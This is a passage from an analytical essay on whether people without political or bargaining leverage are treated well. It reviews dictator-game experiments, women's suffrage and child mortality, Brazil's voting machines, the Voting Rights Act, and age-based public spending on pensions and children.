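This doesn't refute Handgraaf and colleagues. There were only 16 groups in each of those two conditions, so the data can't rule out that powerless recipients got around ten points more than recipients with a weak veto. A proposer may also feel less responsible for each of three recipients than for a single one.

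In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* (2014), Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing tried to measure how much people care about others separately from how they bargain. Pairs of students in Zurich bargained online over who would do 300 simple sums. One proposed a split, and if the other refused it, the total doubled to 600 and was divided in a way that depended on who had more power. Proposers made more selfish offers when the responder was weak than when power was even. Afterwards, every participant could give part of a 17-franc payment to the Red Cross, and the amount they gave had no clear relation to their power in the game. Ciampaglia and colleagues conclude that power may change how people bargain without changing how much they care about others.

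I say "weak" with some reservation here 

because even the weak responder could do real damage. If the proposer offered to do 30 of the 300 sums, a refusal left him with 270 and the responder with 330. That cost the responder 60 extra sums and the proposer 240. No responder in the experiment was as powerless as a dictator's recipient, so the results say nothing about a bonus for having no power at all.

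Proposers also made more selfish offers when they were the weak party, which doesn't fit a simple account of leverage. They may have expected a refusal whatever they did. In *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, by contrast, people in a weak position raised their offers.

### How easily the giving shrinks

In a dictator game where the dictator can only give or keep money, giving something is the only way to look decent. John List (2007) also let some dictators take money. Both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5 that he could share. When dictators could only give or keep, 71 percent gave something. That fell to 35 percent when they could also take $1 from the other player, and to 10 percent when they could take all $5. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal in his experiments.

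Engel reported that the option to take made no significant difference to giving across the studies he combined. Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann rechecked his analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on this point. In their analysis, the option clearly reduced giving.

These results make it hard to interpret the 28.3 percent as the weight people give to a stranger's welfare. Someone who cared about the recipient's income for its own sake would not stop giving because a more selfish option was added. Many dictators seem instead to follow a norm against choosing the most selfish option available, so what the norm requires depends on the options. The norm still protects people somewhat, since many of List's dictators took less than they could have.

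Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let dictators avoid learning how their choice affected the other person. In their basic game, a dictator could choose $6 for himself and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. About 74 percent chose the equal split. In a second version, dictators still saw their own payments of $6 and $5, but the other person's payments were hidden, and the $6 option was equally likely to be better or worse for that person. Dictators could reveal the hidden payments for free by clicking a button, but about 44 percent didn't. When the hidden payments were the same as in the basic game, only 38 percent of dictators chose the equal split.

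Voters and ministers are usually in the same position as participants in the second version of the experiment. Few of them ever see the inside of a children's home or a prison, and they can easily avoid finding out what happens there. If this experiment is a guide, inspections, published statistics and newspaper reports can improve the treatment of people without leverage even if nobody comes to care about them more.

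Making people feel more for the recipient seems to affect generosity less than one might expect. In *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity in a Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game* (2019), 474 dictators at the University of Cologne chose between keeping 8 of 10 euros and splitting the money equally. Before choosing, about half wrote for five minutes about how the recipient might feel and how the decision would affect her, while the others wrote about the weather. In the first group, 37 percent chose the equal split, compared with 31 percent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

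The title slightly overstates the data. The difference of six percentage points has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, so the exercise might have had no effect or raised equal splits by as much as 15 points. It also barely increased empathy, as it was supposed to do. On a scale from 0 to 6, average empathy was 2.7 after the exercise and 2.2 without it. The experiment makes it unlikely that a brief appeal to imagine a stranger's feelings would change how most people divide money, but strong sympathy for a particular person might still matter a great deal.

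### Recipients who come later

People who will live in the future have no leverage over anyone alive now. Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues modeled this in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014) with a game in which later groups can neither reward nor punish earlier ones. Each group of five players shares a pool of 100 units, and each player can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group. If they take more, the next group and all later ones get nothing.

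When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most took a sustainable amount, but a minority took far more. If four players take 10 each, a fifth who takes 20 brings the total to 60, which is enough to destroy the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then had all five players vote on an amount and gave each player the median (middle) amount. Groups consistently preserved the pool under this rule.

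A rough calculation shows how much the rule matters, even if nobody's concern for the future changes. Suppose two thirds of people want to take 10, the rest want to take 20, and groups of five are formed at random. With individual decisions, the pool survives only if all five players want to take 10, which happens about 13 percent of the time. With median voting, it survives if at least three do, which happens 79 percent of the time.

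Voting had a second benefit in the experiment. Some players were willing to take less from the pool only if others did too, and a binding vote assured them that their restraint wouldn't be wasted. When the vote bound only some of the players, it no longer protected the pool.

Median voting can also hurt the people who come later, because what they receive depends on what the majority wants to give them. If only 40 percent of people were restrained, median voting would preserve the pool about 32 percent of the time in groups of five, and almost never in a large electorate.

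Another approach is to appoint someone to represent people who cannot answer back. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), had groups of three choose between a larger payment now, which would leave later groups worse off, and a smaller one that wouldn't. Of the ordinary groups, 28 percent chose the smaller payment. When one member was assigned to speak for the next generation, 60 percent did. The representative had no extra power over the other two, and the next generation had no way to check what she did for them.

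A proxy vote would go further by giving voters a second ballot to cast for people who can't vote. Its effect depends on whether voters use that ballot as intended. Suppose two of five voters favour the future and three favour themselves. If all five cast both ballots the same way, the future loses by six votes to four instead of three to two. It wins only if at least two of the three selfish voters cast their second ballot for it. People who can't vote would then have leverage only through voters who care about them, as with a mother's vote for her son's day centre.

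### From student volunteers to governments

Most of these experiments involve about ten euros. Brañas-Garza (2024), in *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games*, found no significant difference in average giving between small real payments and imaginary money, so a small payment may not test sincerity well. Small stakes are less of a problem for studying voters, because each taxpayer's share of one person's care is also small. A year's place in an English children's home costs each British taxpayer about a penny. A whole system of support costs each person more than the laboratory stakes. American public spending on people with intellectual and developmental disabilities is roughly $240 a year per inhabitant, and dictator games reveal little about whether people would willingly pay that every year.

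The heavy use of students probably makes people look more selfish than they are, since Engel found that students give less than other adults. The presence of an experimenter makes people look more generous. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran a dictator game in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. In Ciampaglia and colleagues' anonymous online experiment, where participants had worked for their money, fewer than a third gave anything to the Red Cross. Which condition is closer to politics depends on who is deciding, because ministers act in public and voters cast their ballots in private.

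Experimenters also usually assign the powerful role at random, which is not how people gain power in government. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, some participants lied to become the proposer. They gave less than honest proposers when the recipient had no veto, but the difference shrank or reversed when the recipient had one. If politics attracts people who will cheat to get power, the average ruler is less generous than the average dictator in these experiments, and the difference is largest in how they treat people without leverage.

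Institutions also make decisions jointly. When two bargainers had to agree on how to divide money between themselves and a powerless third person, they gave her something only if both were willing to give up the same amount, so the less generous of the two set the limit. Under the median rule in the game with future generations, the less generous players were outvoted. The same mix of kind and selfish people can therefore treat someone without leverage well or badly, depending on whether a decision needs everyone's consent or only a majority's.

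The recipients in these games are mostly anonymous fellow students, who differ from the dictator only in the role they were randomly assigned. Surveys of deservingness suggest that the choice of recipients matters, because the public wants to help some groups much more than others. The games' short duration is a bigger limitation. The longest with the same players lasted 20 rounds and took under an hour, whereas the test of lasting service set out earlier requires a generation. Dictators also decide afresh each time, while an English council has a legal duty to pay because Parliament wrote an earlier willingness to pay into law.

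## What changed when groups, or their relatives, gained or lost the vote

A new voting law changes a large group's leverage on a known date, while the group's needs and work stay much as they were the week before. This is roughly what an experimenter does by giving a recipient a veto, except that outside the laboratory other conditions keep changing too. American child mortality, for example, fell steeply in the early twentieth century, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any law from that period appear to have saved children's lives.

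Comparing states that gave women the vote at different times helps separate the law's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose State A gives women the vote in 1914 and State B waits until 1919, and each has 1,000 child deaths in 1913. By 1916, A has 800 and B has 880. B's fall of 120 is an estimate of what would have happened in A without the law, so the law's estimated effect is 80 fewer deaths. When B changes its law in 1919, A becomes the comparison. If dozens of states change their laws at different dates, a coincidence would have to repeat many times to produce the same pattern. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, still assumes that child deaths in A and B would have followed parallel trends without the law. That assumption fails if A enfranchised women because its politics were already turning towards child welfare.

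### When mothers could vote

Children are a good test of leverage through others, because they never got the vote themselves. Wyoming, then a territory, gave women the vote in 1869, and 29 of the 48 states had done so by the time the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide in 1920. Using the laws passed after 1900, Miller (2008) found in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent once women could vote, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide.

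Legislators' votes and public spending changed first. According to the *Online Data Appendix Supplement* to Miller's paper, senators from states that had enfranchised women cast about 26 percent more votes that Miller classed as progressive, though voting in the House of Representatives didn't change. State spending on social services rose by about 23 percent, city spending on charities, hospitals and corrections by about 57 percent, and city spending on health and sanitation by about 6 percent. *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, 2018) reports that Miller and an earlier study found growth in health spending of up to 36 percent.

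The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Bacteriologists had recently worked out the ways many infections spread, but parents still had to learn to boil milk, wash their hands and keep meat cold. Deaths from diphtheria and meningitis each fell by about 21 percent, and deaths of under-twos from diarrhoea fell by about 11 percent. Deaths from cancer, heart disease and accidents barely changed. Tuberculosis and pneumonia showed no clear change, though general prosperity would probably have reduced both.

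Politicians seem to have acted out of fear of women's votes. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which provided over $1 million a year for mothers' and children's health. A draft of *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006) quotes a historian's view that the main force behind the Act was "fear of being punished at the polls." Nobody yet knew how women would vote. Kose and colleagues found that senators who served both before and after suffrage opposed progressive bills less often afterward and abstained more, which looks more like caution than a change in their views.

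Miller checked in several ways whether suffrage had merely coincided with a kinder political mood. Neither child deaths nor spending changed unusually in the six years before a law passed. States that held a constitutional convention or a referendum on women's suffrage, but did not adopt it, presumably had some of the same mood. They saw no comparable improvement, and only one of 34 estimates for them was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Miller also found no significant difference between states that chose suffrage and the twelve on which the Nineteenth Amendment imposed it.

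That last check is weaker than it sounds, because its margins of error are wider than the whole effect of suffrage, so it could easily have missed a large difference. Still, most of the estimates show bigger improvements in the states that hadn't wanted the law, which is the opposite of what a sceptic would expect.

Geography is a more serious problem, because western states enfranchised women early and the West differed from the rest of the country in many other ways. When Miller compared states only with others in the same region in the same year, the estimated fall in deaths between the ages of 1 and 19 was about 6 to 9 percent, depending on age and sex. The estimated rise in state social spending halved to about 11 percent, and the rise in city health and sanitation spending became too small to distinguish from zero. The true effect on mortality is therefore probably nearer the bottom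 of Miller's range than the top.

Another problem could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. After 1920 every state had women's suffrage, so late adopters could be compared only with early adopters. If suffrage was still improving health in the early states, the late adopters' gains would look smaller by comparison, and the estimated effect would most likely be too small.

Some of the early gains didn't last (Morgan-Collins 2018). This may be because politicians at first overestimated how differently women would vote, then relaxed when they learned otherwise.

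### Schooling, including for children whose mothers still couldn't vote

Miller found no clear effect on state education spending. But states paid less than a fifth of the cost of local schools at the time, so Kose and colleagues collected city records. They found that school spending rose 13.9 percent within five years after women gained the vote.

They also used later censuses to compare people from the same region and birth year who had been younger or older than 15 when their state enfranchised women. Spending all of childhood under women's suffrage added about a year of schooling for white southerners, who had previously averaged 8.0 years. It added 0.3 to 0.5 years for white children in the Northeast and West, who had averaged 9.0, and 0.9 years for Black children, who had averaged 5.2.

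The gain in schooling for Black southern children is surprising, because literacy tests, poll taxes and the threat of violence kept most Black women in the South from voting, so most of these children's parents had gained no electoral leverage. Kose and colleagues suggest two explanations. Black women's organisations sometimes persuaded white women's organisations to ask for money on their behalf, which led, among other things, to a school for Black girls in South Carolina. Some of the new money also probably reached Black schools because officials divided budgets by fixed formulas or habit.

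The second route is spillover, and the data allow a rough estimate of its size. When local education spending in the South grew by 10 percent, spending on white schools grew by the same percentage and spending on Black schools by 5.2 to 6.3 percent. Southern school spending rose by 23 percent after suffrage, so if the same proportions held, Black schools got about 12 to 14 percent more. Black schools had started with much less money, so the gap in dollars widened considerably.

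Carruthers and Wanamaker (2015), in *Municipal Housekeeping*, reach a less favorable conclusion about the same period. They attribute up to a third of the growth in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment, but white schools gained far more than Black ones. They conclude that women's suffrage widened racial inequality in school spending and delayed the later catch-up in Black education. Both findings can be true, because an extra dollar may buy more schooling where there was little to begin with. The extra schooling came with higher earnings elsewhere, but not for Black southerners, probably because their schools were poor and employers discriminated against them.

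People without leverage can benefit when others gain it, but they get less than the new voters wanted for their own children. They may also fall further behind even as they benefit.

### What the mothers' vote shows about care

Miller's study shows what happened when mothers, who on average seem to have put more weight on children's health than fathers did, could vote too. Most of these children already had leverage through their fathers' votes, so the study can't show what happens to children whom no voter cares about.

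The vote gave women leverage, but children gained from it only because women wanted different things from men and voted accordingly. Suppose 100 men vote, and 40 of them want a children's clinic. Then women get the vote but turn out at half the rate of men, as Kose and colleagues estimate they did, which adds 50 voters. If 40 percent of the women want the clinic, support stays at 40 percent and the clinic still loses. If 80 percent of the women want it, it gets 80 votes out of 150 and wins.

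That choice may have been partly self-interested, since a mother also benefits when she no longer has to nurse a child through diphtheria. But self-interest doesn't easily explain spending on other people's children, and there was some of that too. A year after suffrage, according to a history that Kose and colleagues quote, North Carolina's legislators passed "unusually liberal appropriations" for the state's educational and child-caring institutions. The children in those institutions are the closest this evidence comes to the orphan with no family, though one state's budget is thin evidence.

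Women's political power hasn't always favoured children. In *Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice*, Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2023) studied sulfa drugs, the first antibiotics, which reached the United States in 1937 and could treat both childhood pneumonia and infections after childbirth. Six years later, deaths in childbirth had fallen by an extra 15 percent in the states that had enfranchised women before 1920, while child pneumonia deaths had fallen at about the same rate in both groups of states. All American women could vote by 1937, so the study compares states where women had been voting for longer and shorter periods, not voters with non-voters. It still suggests that women's extra influence went towards their own health and brought no additional benefit for children in this case.

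Evidence on women who hold office is also mixed. *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality* (Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues, 2020) found lower under-five mortality in Brazilian municipalities that had elected a female mayor. An earlier study of American cities, which Kose and colleagues cite, found that electing women to local office had little effect on spending.

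### Letting parents vote for their children

If a mother's vote helps her child, a natural next step is to give her a second vote to cast for the child. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed this in 1986, in a scheme now called Demeny voting. Custodial parents would vote on behalf of anyone under the voting age, for example with mothers voting for daughters and fathers for sons.

In *Demographic pressures for change in political-institutional arrangements governing intergenerational transfers*, Demeny (2011) argues that ageing electorates favour the old because voters have different time horizons. Most of today's voters will be dead by mid-century, while most children under ten will probably live to see the next century. He has also suggested an upper house elected by votes weighted in proportion to each person's remaining life expectancy.

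Lee Kuan Yew raised the idea in an interview in the 1990s, members of the German Bundestag debated it at length in 2004, and newspapers in Japan and New Zealand took it up later. Demeny concedes that it faces "numerous valid objections" and has almost no chance of adoption. He thinks the main reason to propose it is to make voters notice whom they're leaving out.

Demeny voting would let parents cast votes on behalf of their children. In a town with 800 adults, 300 of them parents with 200 children between them, it would raise the parents' share of the votes from 37.5 to 50 percent. Women's suffrage brought in people who on average wanted different things from existing voters, whereas Demeny voting would give extra weight to people who already vote. Whether children would benefit depends, as with any proxy vote, on how parents used the extra ballots. If they voted mainly for their own convenience,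 they might get tax cuts rather than better schools.

The proposal also does least for the children who most need a substitute for leverage, such as those in council-run homes. They have no custodial parent in the ordinary sense. Unless someone assigned their votes to a foster carer or an official, they would have no ballot, unlike other children.

### When people's own votes began to count

Comparisons between countries haven't settled whether giving poorer people political power gets them more from government. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, calls the evidence "mixed and puzzling". Some studies find that democratisation raises public spending, while others find no difference in policy between democracies and autocracies. His study avoids many of the difficulties of comparing countries because it uses a change that no one made to help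 the poor.

In the early 1990s, 23 percent of Brazilian adults couldn't read or write a simple note, yet a voter had to write a candidate's name or number on the ballot paper. Officials threw out large numbers of blank and spoiled ballots. The government then introduced voting machines to count votes faster. The machines had a keypad like a telephone's, showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed a wrong number. Wasted votes fell, which the machines' head designer described as "a surprise."

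A change in public attitudes is therefore an unlikely explanation for what followed. Poor Brazilians already had the legal right to vote, and the voting machines made more of their votes count.

In the 1998 election, only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got the machines, because there weren't enough for the rest. Fujiwara compared places just above and below the cutoff, which should be alike in most other ways. The machines cut wasted votes in state legislature elections by more than 10 percent of total turnout, and the effect was larger where more people were illiterate. Left-wing parties also gained.

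State governments serve municipalities on both sides of the cutoff, so studying their spending required another method. Suppose 70 percent of one state's voters live in municipalities above the cutoff, compared with 30 percent in another. The first state gets most of its machines in 1998, and the second gets most of them in 2002, when everyone votes electronically. If the machines affect policy, the first state should pull ahead after 1998 and the second should catch up after 2002. A hidden cause could produce that pattern only if it reversed direction at the same time.

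Making roughly a tenth of Brazilian voters' ballots count raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by about a third over eight years. Poorer Brazilians rely mostly on public health care. The share of uneducated mothers who had more than seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by half a percentage point. More educated mothers saw no such change. The unborn children had no votes, so some of this benefit reached them through other people's votes.

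Non-citizens can gain the vote only if citizens decide to share power with them. Sweden let resident foreigners vote in local elections from 1975. In *Inclusion and Public Policy*, Vernby (2013) studied the resulting changes in each municipality's electorate and found that spending on education and on social and family services increased substantially where non-citizens made up a significant share of the electorate.

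The Swedish evidence is less conclusive than the Brazilian study because the Swedish reform came from people who already wanted to do more for immigrants, whereas Brazil's voting machines did not come from a campaign for the poor. *Enfranchisement as a Tool for Integration* (Ericsson 2021) argues that Swedish politicians wanted to speed up the integration of immigrants and were not acting mainly on a theory of democracy. Governments with that goal might also have spent more on schools and family services in places with many immigrants, even if the immigrants had never voted. Vernby chose his data to deal with this general kind of bias, and the vote may well have been the main cause.

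### Black southerners, who gained the vote after losing it

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished literacy tests for voters in seven of the eleven southern states. Just before the Act, fewer than 8 percent of voting-age Black people in Mississippi were registered. By 1967, more than half of voting-age Black people were registered in every southern state, according to *Valuing the Vote*, a 2012 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

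In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) studied how state governments distributed money among counties after some states had to give up literacy tests for voters in 1965. Counties with many Black residents might have gained for reasons unrelated to voting, such as federal pressure on segregated schools. Cascio and Washington therefore tested whether these counties gained more, relative to whiter counties in the same state, in states that had to give up the tests than in states that had none. The published version (2014) covers 20 years and finds larger relative increases in both turnout and state money in the states that gave up the tests.

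Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports that state transfers per person rose by 0.57 percent for each percentage point of Black residents, along with an overall relative increase of 16.4 percent. At 0.57 percent per point, a county that was 60 percent Black gained almost 30 percent more than one that was 10 percent Black. Transfers rose roughly in proportion to turnout.

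However, these payments went to counties, many of which white officials still controlled, so a state could send a county more school money without it reaching Black pupils. According to History News Network, many white-run governments responded to the Act by redrawing boundaries and changing voting rules to dilute the Black vote, and undoing this took decades of litigation. People may need representation as well as the vote to benefit much from their leverage.

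The best evidence on losing the vote comes from the same region. In the decades after Reconstruction, southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests at different times. Suresh Naidu's *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012) compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. The restrictions cut overall turnout by 8 to 22 percent and the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 percent, with no significant change in white schools.

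This rules out a general budget crisis. But white legislators who disenfranchised Black voters may also have become more hostile to Black schools and would have cut them anyway, which is harder to rule out. The neighbouring counties being compared have similar farms and labour markets, but they are under different state legislatures. Naidu's result and Cascio and Washington's together make a stronger case for an effect of leverage, because money moved away from Black residents when they lost the vote and towards the places where they lived when they regained it.

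### What people received without the vote

These studies all measure what happens when people have more or less leverage. The stronger claim in the dependence thesis is about what people would get with no leverage at all, which none of the studies measures directly.

Extending the trend backwards gives implausible results. In the South after 1965, state money was roughly proportional to turnout. If that always held, a county where nobody voted would get nothing. In Brazil, counting the ballots of an extra tenth of voters raised public health spending by a third. If that relationship were linear, the spending would fall to zero once about another 30 percent of voters' ballots went uncounted. The actual relationship must stop being linear at some point, and no study here has data from the range where that happens.

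What each group received before gaining the vote or after losing it is a better guide. The Brazilian figures in the table below are rough because they were calculated backwards from Fujiwara's percentages.

| Group | What it received | Leverage it still had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black southern children after disenfranchisement | About 77 to 90 percent of the teachers per child they would otherwise have had | Their parents' work, and the option of moving away |
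| Black children in the US before women's suffrage | 5.2 years of schooling on average, against 8.0 for white southerners | The same, and some votes outside the South |
| Poor Brazilians before voting machines | State health spending of about 10 percent of budgets; more than seven prenatal visits for about a third of uneducated mothers | Work, protest, and the ballots of poor people who could fill them in |
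| American children before their mothers could vote | Some city health programmes and, from 1912, a federal Children's Bureau | Their fathers' votes and their mothers' organisations |

Black southerners lost a good deal when they lost much of their electoral leverage, but they kept most of their teachers. This may well be because southern landowners needed Black workers and didn't want them to leave, which would fit the view that institutions serve people only out of need. Some did leave, and Naidu found that the Black population of the affected counties fell by about 4 percent. Because the need for labour may explain why the schools survived, we can't tell from them what norms or care would have provided without it.

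The schools that survived were often very poor. Teacher counts and years of attendance are weak measures of what children learned, and a state can keep funding a bad school for a long time. The state also didn't provide everything in the table's second row, since Black communities and northern philanthropists paid for many of the South's Black schools.

The health of American children before women's suffrage is a somewhat better test of care, because many of the improvements came from people whose leverage hadn't recently changed. New York's city government acted against germs in milk. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, a history of American health policy, traces how such city programmes grew into a national movement, with an association against infant mortality in 1909 and the Children's Bureau in 1912, when most American women still couldn't vote. Miller estimates in a draft that women's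 suffrage accounts for nearly 10 percent of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930, so most of the fall had other causes, including rising incomes, better nutrition and cleaner water.

Fathers could vote throughout, and they presumably wanted their children to live. Women's organisations also had influence before most women could vote, and it came partly from norms. According to the historians Miller relies on, legislators found these organisations hard to ignore because the public regarded women as morally superior in matters of home and family.

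Congress created the Children's Bureau to "investigate and report" on the welfare of children, which was fairly cheap. The large sums came with the Sheppard-Towner Act in 1921, a year after women got the vote nationwide. Over the next seven years, the Bureau's programme set up 2,978 permanent prenatal centres and visited more than three million homes.

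## Pensions, children's services and regimes that need few supporters

Old people and children both live largely on what others earn, but only the old can vote. If votes bring better treatment, pensioners should do better than children, and the gap should widen as the number of old voters grows. Between 1960 and the early 1980s, the number of Americans aged 65 and over rose by more than half, while the number of children under 15 fell by about 7 percent.

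Preston's *Children and the Elderly* (1984) showed that poverty rose among children and fell among the elderly, even though fewer children were sharing the money for schools and more old people were competing for pensions and hospital beds. In 1970, 15.6 percent of children under 14 lived in poverty, 37 percent below the elderly rate of 24.6 percent. By 1982, the children's rate had risen to nearly 23 percent, 56 percent above the elderly rate, which had fallen to 14.6 percent.

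### Three reasons to vote for the old

Preston traced the reversal to changes in the family, in politics, and in the industries that serve each group. More parents were separating or never marrying, which left more children poor. He argued that falling enrolment had held down teachers' pay and driven good teachers away, while growing demand drew money and talent into medicine. In politics, he counted three groups with a self-interested reason to support spending on the old: the old themselves, working-age people who might otherwise have to support their parents, and working-age people who expect to be old one day. Spending on children has an equivalent of only the second group, the children's parents, because children can't vote and adults won't be children again.

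The second group acts partly out of care or a norm of family duty, because a pension saves a daughter money only if she would otherwise feel obliged to support her mother. The third group can act without either motive.

The number of older Americans was rising relative to the number of children. The average 40-year-old couple in 1980 had 2.59 living parents and 2.72 children. If birth and death rates stayed at their 1980 levels, later couples of that age would have 2.88 living parents and 1.78 children. Older people were also more likely to vote. In the 1982 congressional election, 65 percent of Americans aged 65 to 74 voted, more than double the rate among people in their twenties. Turnout was 60.5 percent among heads of families with no children under 18 and 38.1 percent among those whose children were all under six.

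Most old voters have children and grandchildren, but this didn't make them vote like parents with children in school. When a 1983 Gallup poll asked people whether they would pay higher taxes for local schools, those under 50 split evenly, while those aged 50 and over opposed the idea by 62 percent to 28.

The timing fits Preston's political explanation less well. In the 1966 election, people over 65 still voted at a lower rate than any age group between 35 and 64. Yet Medicare, the federal health programme for the elderly, spent $3.4 billion in 1967. Spending on that scale came before older people had their advantage in turnout, and may have helped create it by giving them benefits to defend.

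Public spending per person, counting all levels of government, was three times as high for the old as for children in 1960. The ratio was the same in 1979, after two decades of growth in the number of old voters, though the dollar gap had widened because both amounts grew quickly.

After 1979, government support for children and for the old did diverge. The main cash benefit for poor families reached 72 children for every 100 in poverty in 1979 and only 52 in 1982, while spending on Medicare and on Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, rose by 63 percent. President Reagan proposed large cuts to Social Security, the federal pension system, in 1981 and 1982, and Congress soundly defeated them. This is the best evidence in Preston's paper for the power of old voters, because the same politicians were cutting budgets for both groups and backed down only on cuts affecting the old.

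Politics also explains the fall in poverty among the elderly better than the rise among children. Without public transfers, 56 percent of the elderly would have been poor in 1978. But Preston himself estimates that a change no politician decided on, the growing share of children in families headed by a woman, accounts for 44 percent of the rise in the child poverty rate.

Preston also considered norms, citing an argument that Americans feel responsible for their own children but not for other people's. He suspected that contraception had strengthened this attitude by making children, unlike parents, look like a private choice. He also thought the majority might have trouble identifying with children, because nearly 24 percent of those under 15 were Black or Hispanic, compared with less than 11 percent of the elderly. Such judgements about who deserves help would favour the old even if children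 could vote. Their effect is hard to separate from that of "gray power", as Preston's thesis became known, using only one country's history. Gornick (2006), in *Social Expenditures on Children and the Elderly in OECD Countries, 1980–1995*, widened the comparison to 14 industrialised countries.

The poverty figures are disputed. On the official American measure, children have been poorer than the old since about 1973, and in 2000 the poverty rates were 16 percent for children and 10 percent for the old, according to the Population Reference Bureau. Brady, in *Reconsidering the Divergence between Elderly, Child and Overall Poverty*, argues that the official measure understates poverty by a good deal among the old and by less among children. On his alternative measure, the old were poorer in the 1970s, children were poorer from 1984 to 1997, and the old were poorer again in 2000. So the reversal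 that Preston described happened, but it may not have lasted.

The size of the gap between child and elderly poverty is also uncertain. For 1997, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2000) reports that children were over 80 percent more likely than the elderly to be poor on the official measure, but less than 15 percent more likely on an experimental one. Much depends on how a measure treats medical care. When Preston counted benefits such as Medicare as income, the elderly poverty rate for 1982 fell from 14.6 to 3.5 percent. A newer official measure instead subtracts out-of-pocket medical spending from income, which counts more of the elderly as poor. CEPR's *The Supplemental Poverty Measure* accepts the newer figure for the elderly but argues that the measure substantially understates child poverty because it leaves out most of the care children need.

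### Ten dollars to one, with two corrections

Spending avoids some of these problems. *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age*, Smetters's analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, sorts the 2025 federal budget by the age of the people it benefits. He could assign $4.4 trillion of the $7 trillion total. The rest went on areas such as defence and interest on the national debt. The assigned spending came to $43,700 per person for those aged 65 and over, $7,300 for those aged 26 to 64, and $4,300 for those under 26.

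The ten-to-one ratio between old and young is misleading because it covers only federal spending, and American state and local governments pay for most schooling. The federal government spends only $24 billion on elementary and secondary education, or about $230 for each person under 26. By Preston's figures, federal spending per elderly person in the early 1980s was about eleven times federal spending per child on the main children's programmes. Counting all levels of government, the ratio had been three to one in 1979.

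Pensions also partly repay what people contributed while working, but the repayment is far from exact. General taxation pays for almost 45 percent of Medicare, and many past retirees and some current ones received more than their payroll taxes were worth. The government didn't save those taxes for them either, but mostly spent the money on people who were already old. Retired workers therefore rely on a promise, and why voters keep it still needs explaining.

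Two smaller items in the children's budget are also relevant to the dependence thesis, because some of the children they support have no parents to vote for them. The federal government spent $11 billion on foster care and adoption, and $15 billion on Supplemental Security Income for children, a cash benefit for disabled children in poor households. Together, these sums are less than 1 percent of federal spending on retirees, but they go to far fewer people, so the small total doesn't mean that each child gets little.

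### Why the middle-aged keep pensions going

Smetters explains the survival of pensions with a voting model in which everyone is selfish. In this pay-as-you-go system, workers pay a tax when young and again in middle age, and the government gives the money directly to those who are old at the time. Its long-run return can be no higher than the growth of the wages it taxes, and private investments usually earn more.

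Suppose the three generations are equal in size and wages don't grow. Each worker pays 100 when young and 100 in middle age, so each old person gets 200. Private savings grow by half between one stage of life and the next, which is about 2 percent a year over 20 years. If voters end the scheme, people can save the taxes they would still have owed.

| Voter | Savings in old age if the scheme ends | Pension if it continues | Vote |
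| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 375 | 200 | End it |
| Middle-aged | 150 | 200 | Keep it |
| Old | 0 | 200 | Keep it |

The middle-aged voter decides the outcome. At the start of her working life she would have voted against the scheme, because saving her contributions would have given her 375 in old age and the pension only 200. By middle age she has paid the first 100 and can't recover it by closing the scheme, so she compares the pension of 200 with the 150 she could still get by saving. She would have a reason to close the scheme only if her savings would more than double by old age, which requires a return above about 3.5 percent a year.

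She could do even better by cheating. If she votes to end pensions now and saves her 100, and the next generation revives the scheme when she is old, she ends up with 350. She doesn't cheat because she expects that a generation that refuses to support its elders will get nothing from its successors. Smetters calls this "essentially a social norm". It works only if people expect voters a generation from now to apply it, though nobody has to care about the old.

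This explains more fully why a state keeps paying a retired bus driver who can't take back his past work. He has a vote, and so do the people next in line for a pension. In the example he needs both his own age group's votes and theirs, because if the old couldn't vote, the young and the middle-aged would tie.

Pensions are also the clearest example of the insurance motive. Nearly all voters expect to grow old, and the middle-aged expect it soon, whereas most will never have a stroke at 40 or a disabled child. The motive protects the old so well because the people who decide are almost certain to become old themselves, which is true of very few other groups.

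Under the model, young workers should firmly oppose pensions, but they don't seem to. In a 1982 Gallup poll on how to rescue Social Security's finances, the elderly were only 7 percentage points more likely than other people to favour higher contributions from workers. The young may accept pensions to avoid supporting their own parents, as Preston suggests. They may also think pensions are fair, or they may never have calculated whether they gain or lose from them.

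Schools are harder to explain. Smetters argues that transfers to the young are generally not competitive in politics, though politicians can sometimes bundle them with transfers to the old. He expects the retirees' share to keep rising. Yet American states and towns pay for many years of schooling for almost every child. A selfish middle-aged voter has one reason to approve, because educated workers will earn more and can pay her a larger pension. The idea that children are a good investment goes back at least to the Massachusetts Bay Colony's school law of 1642, quoted by Preston, which justified learning as "profitable to the commonwealth". But neither insurance nor investment explains why voters pay for a severely disabled child.

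### Pensions under dictators

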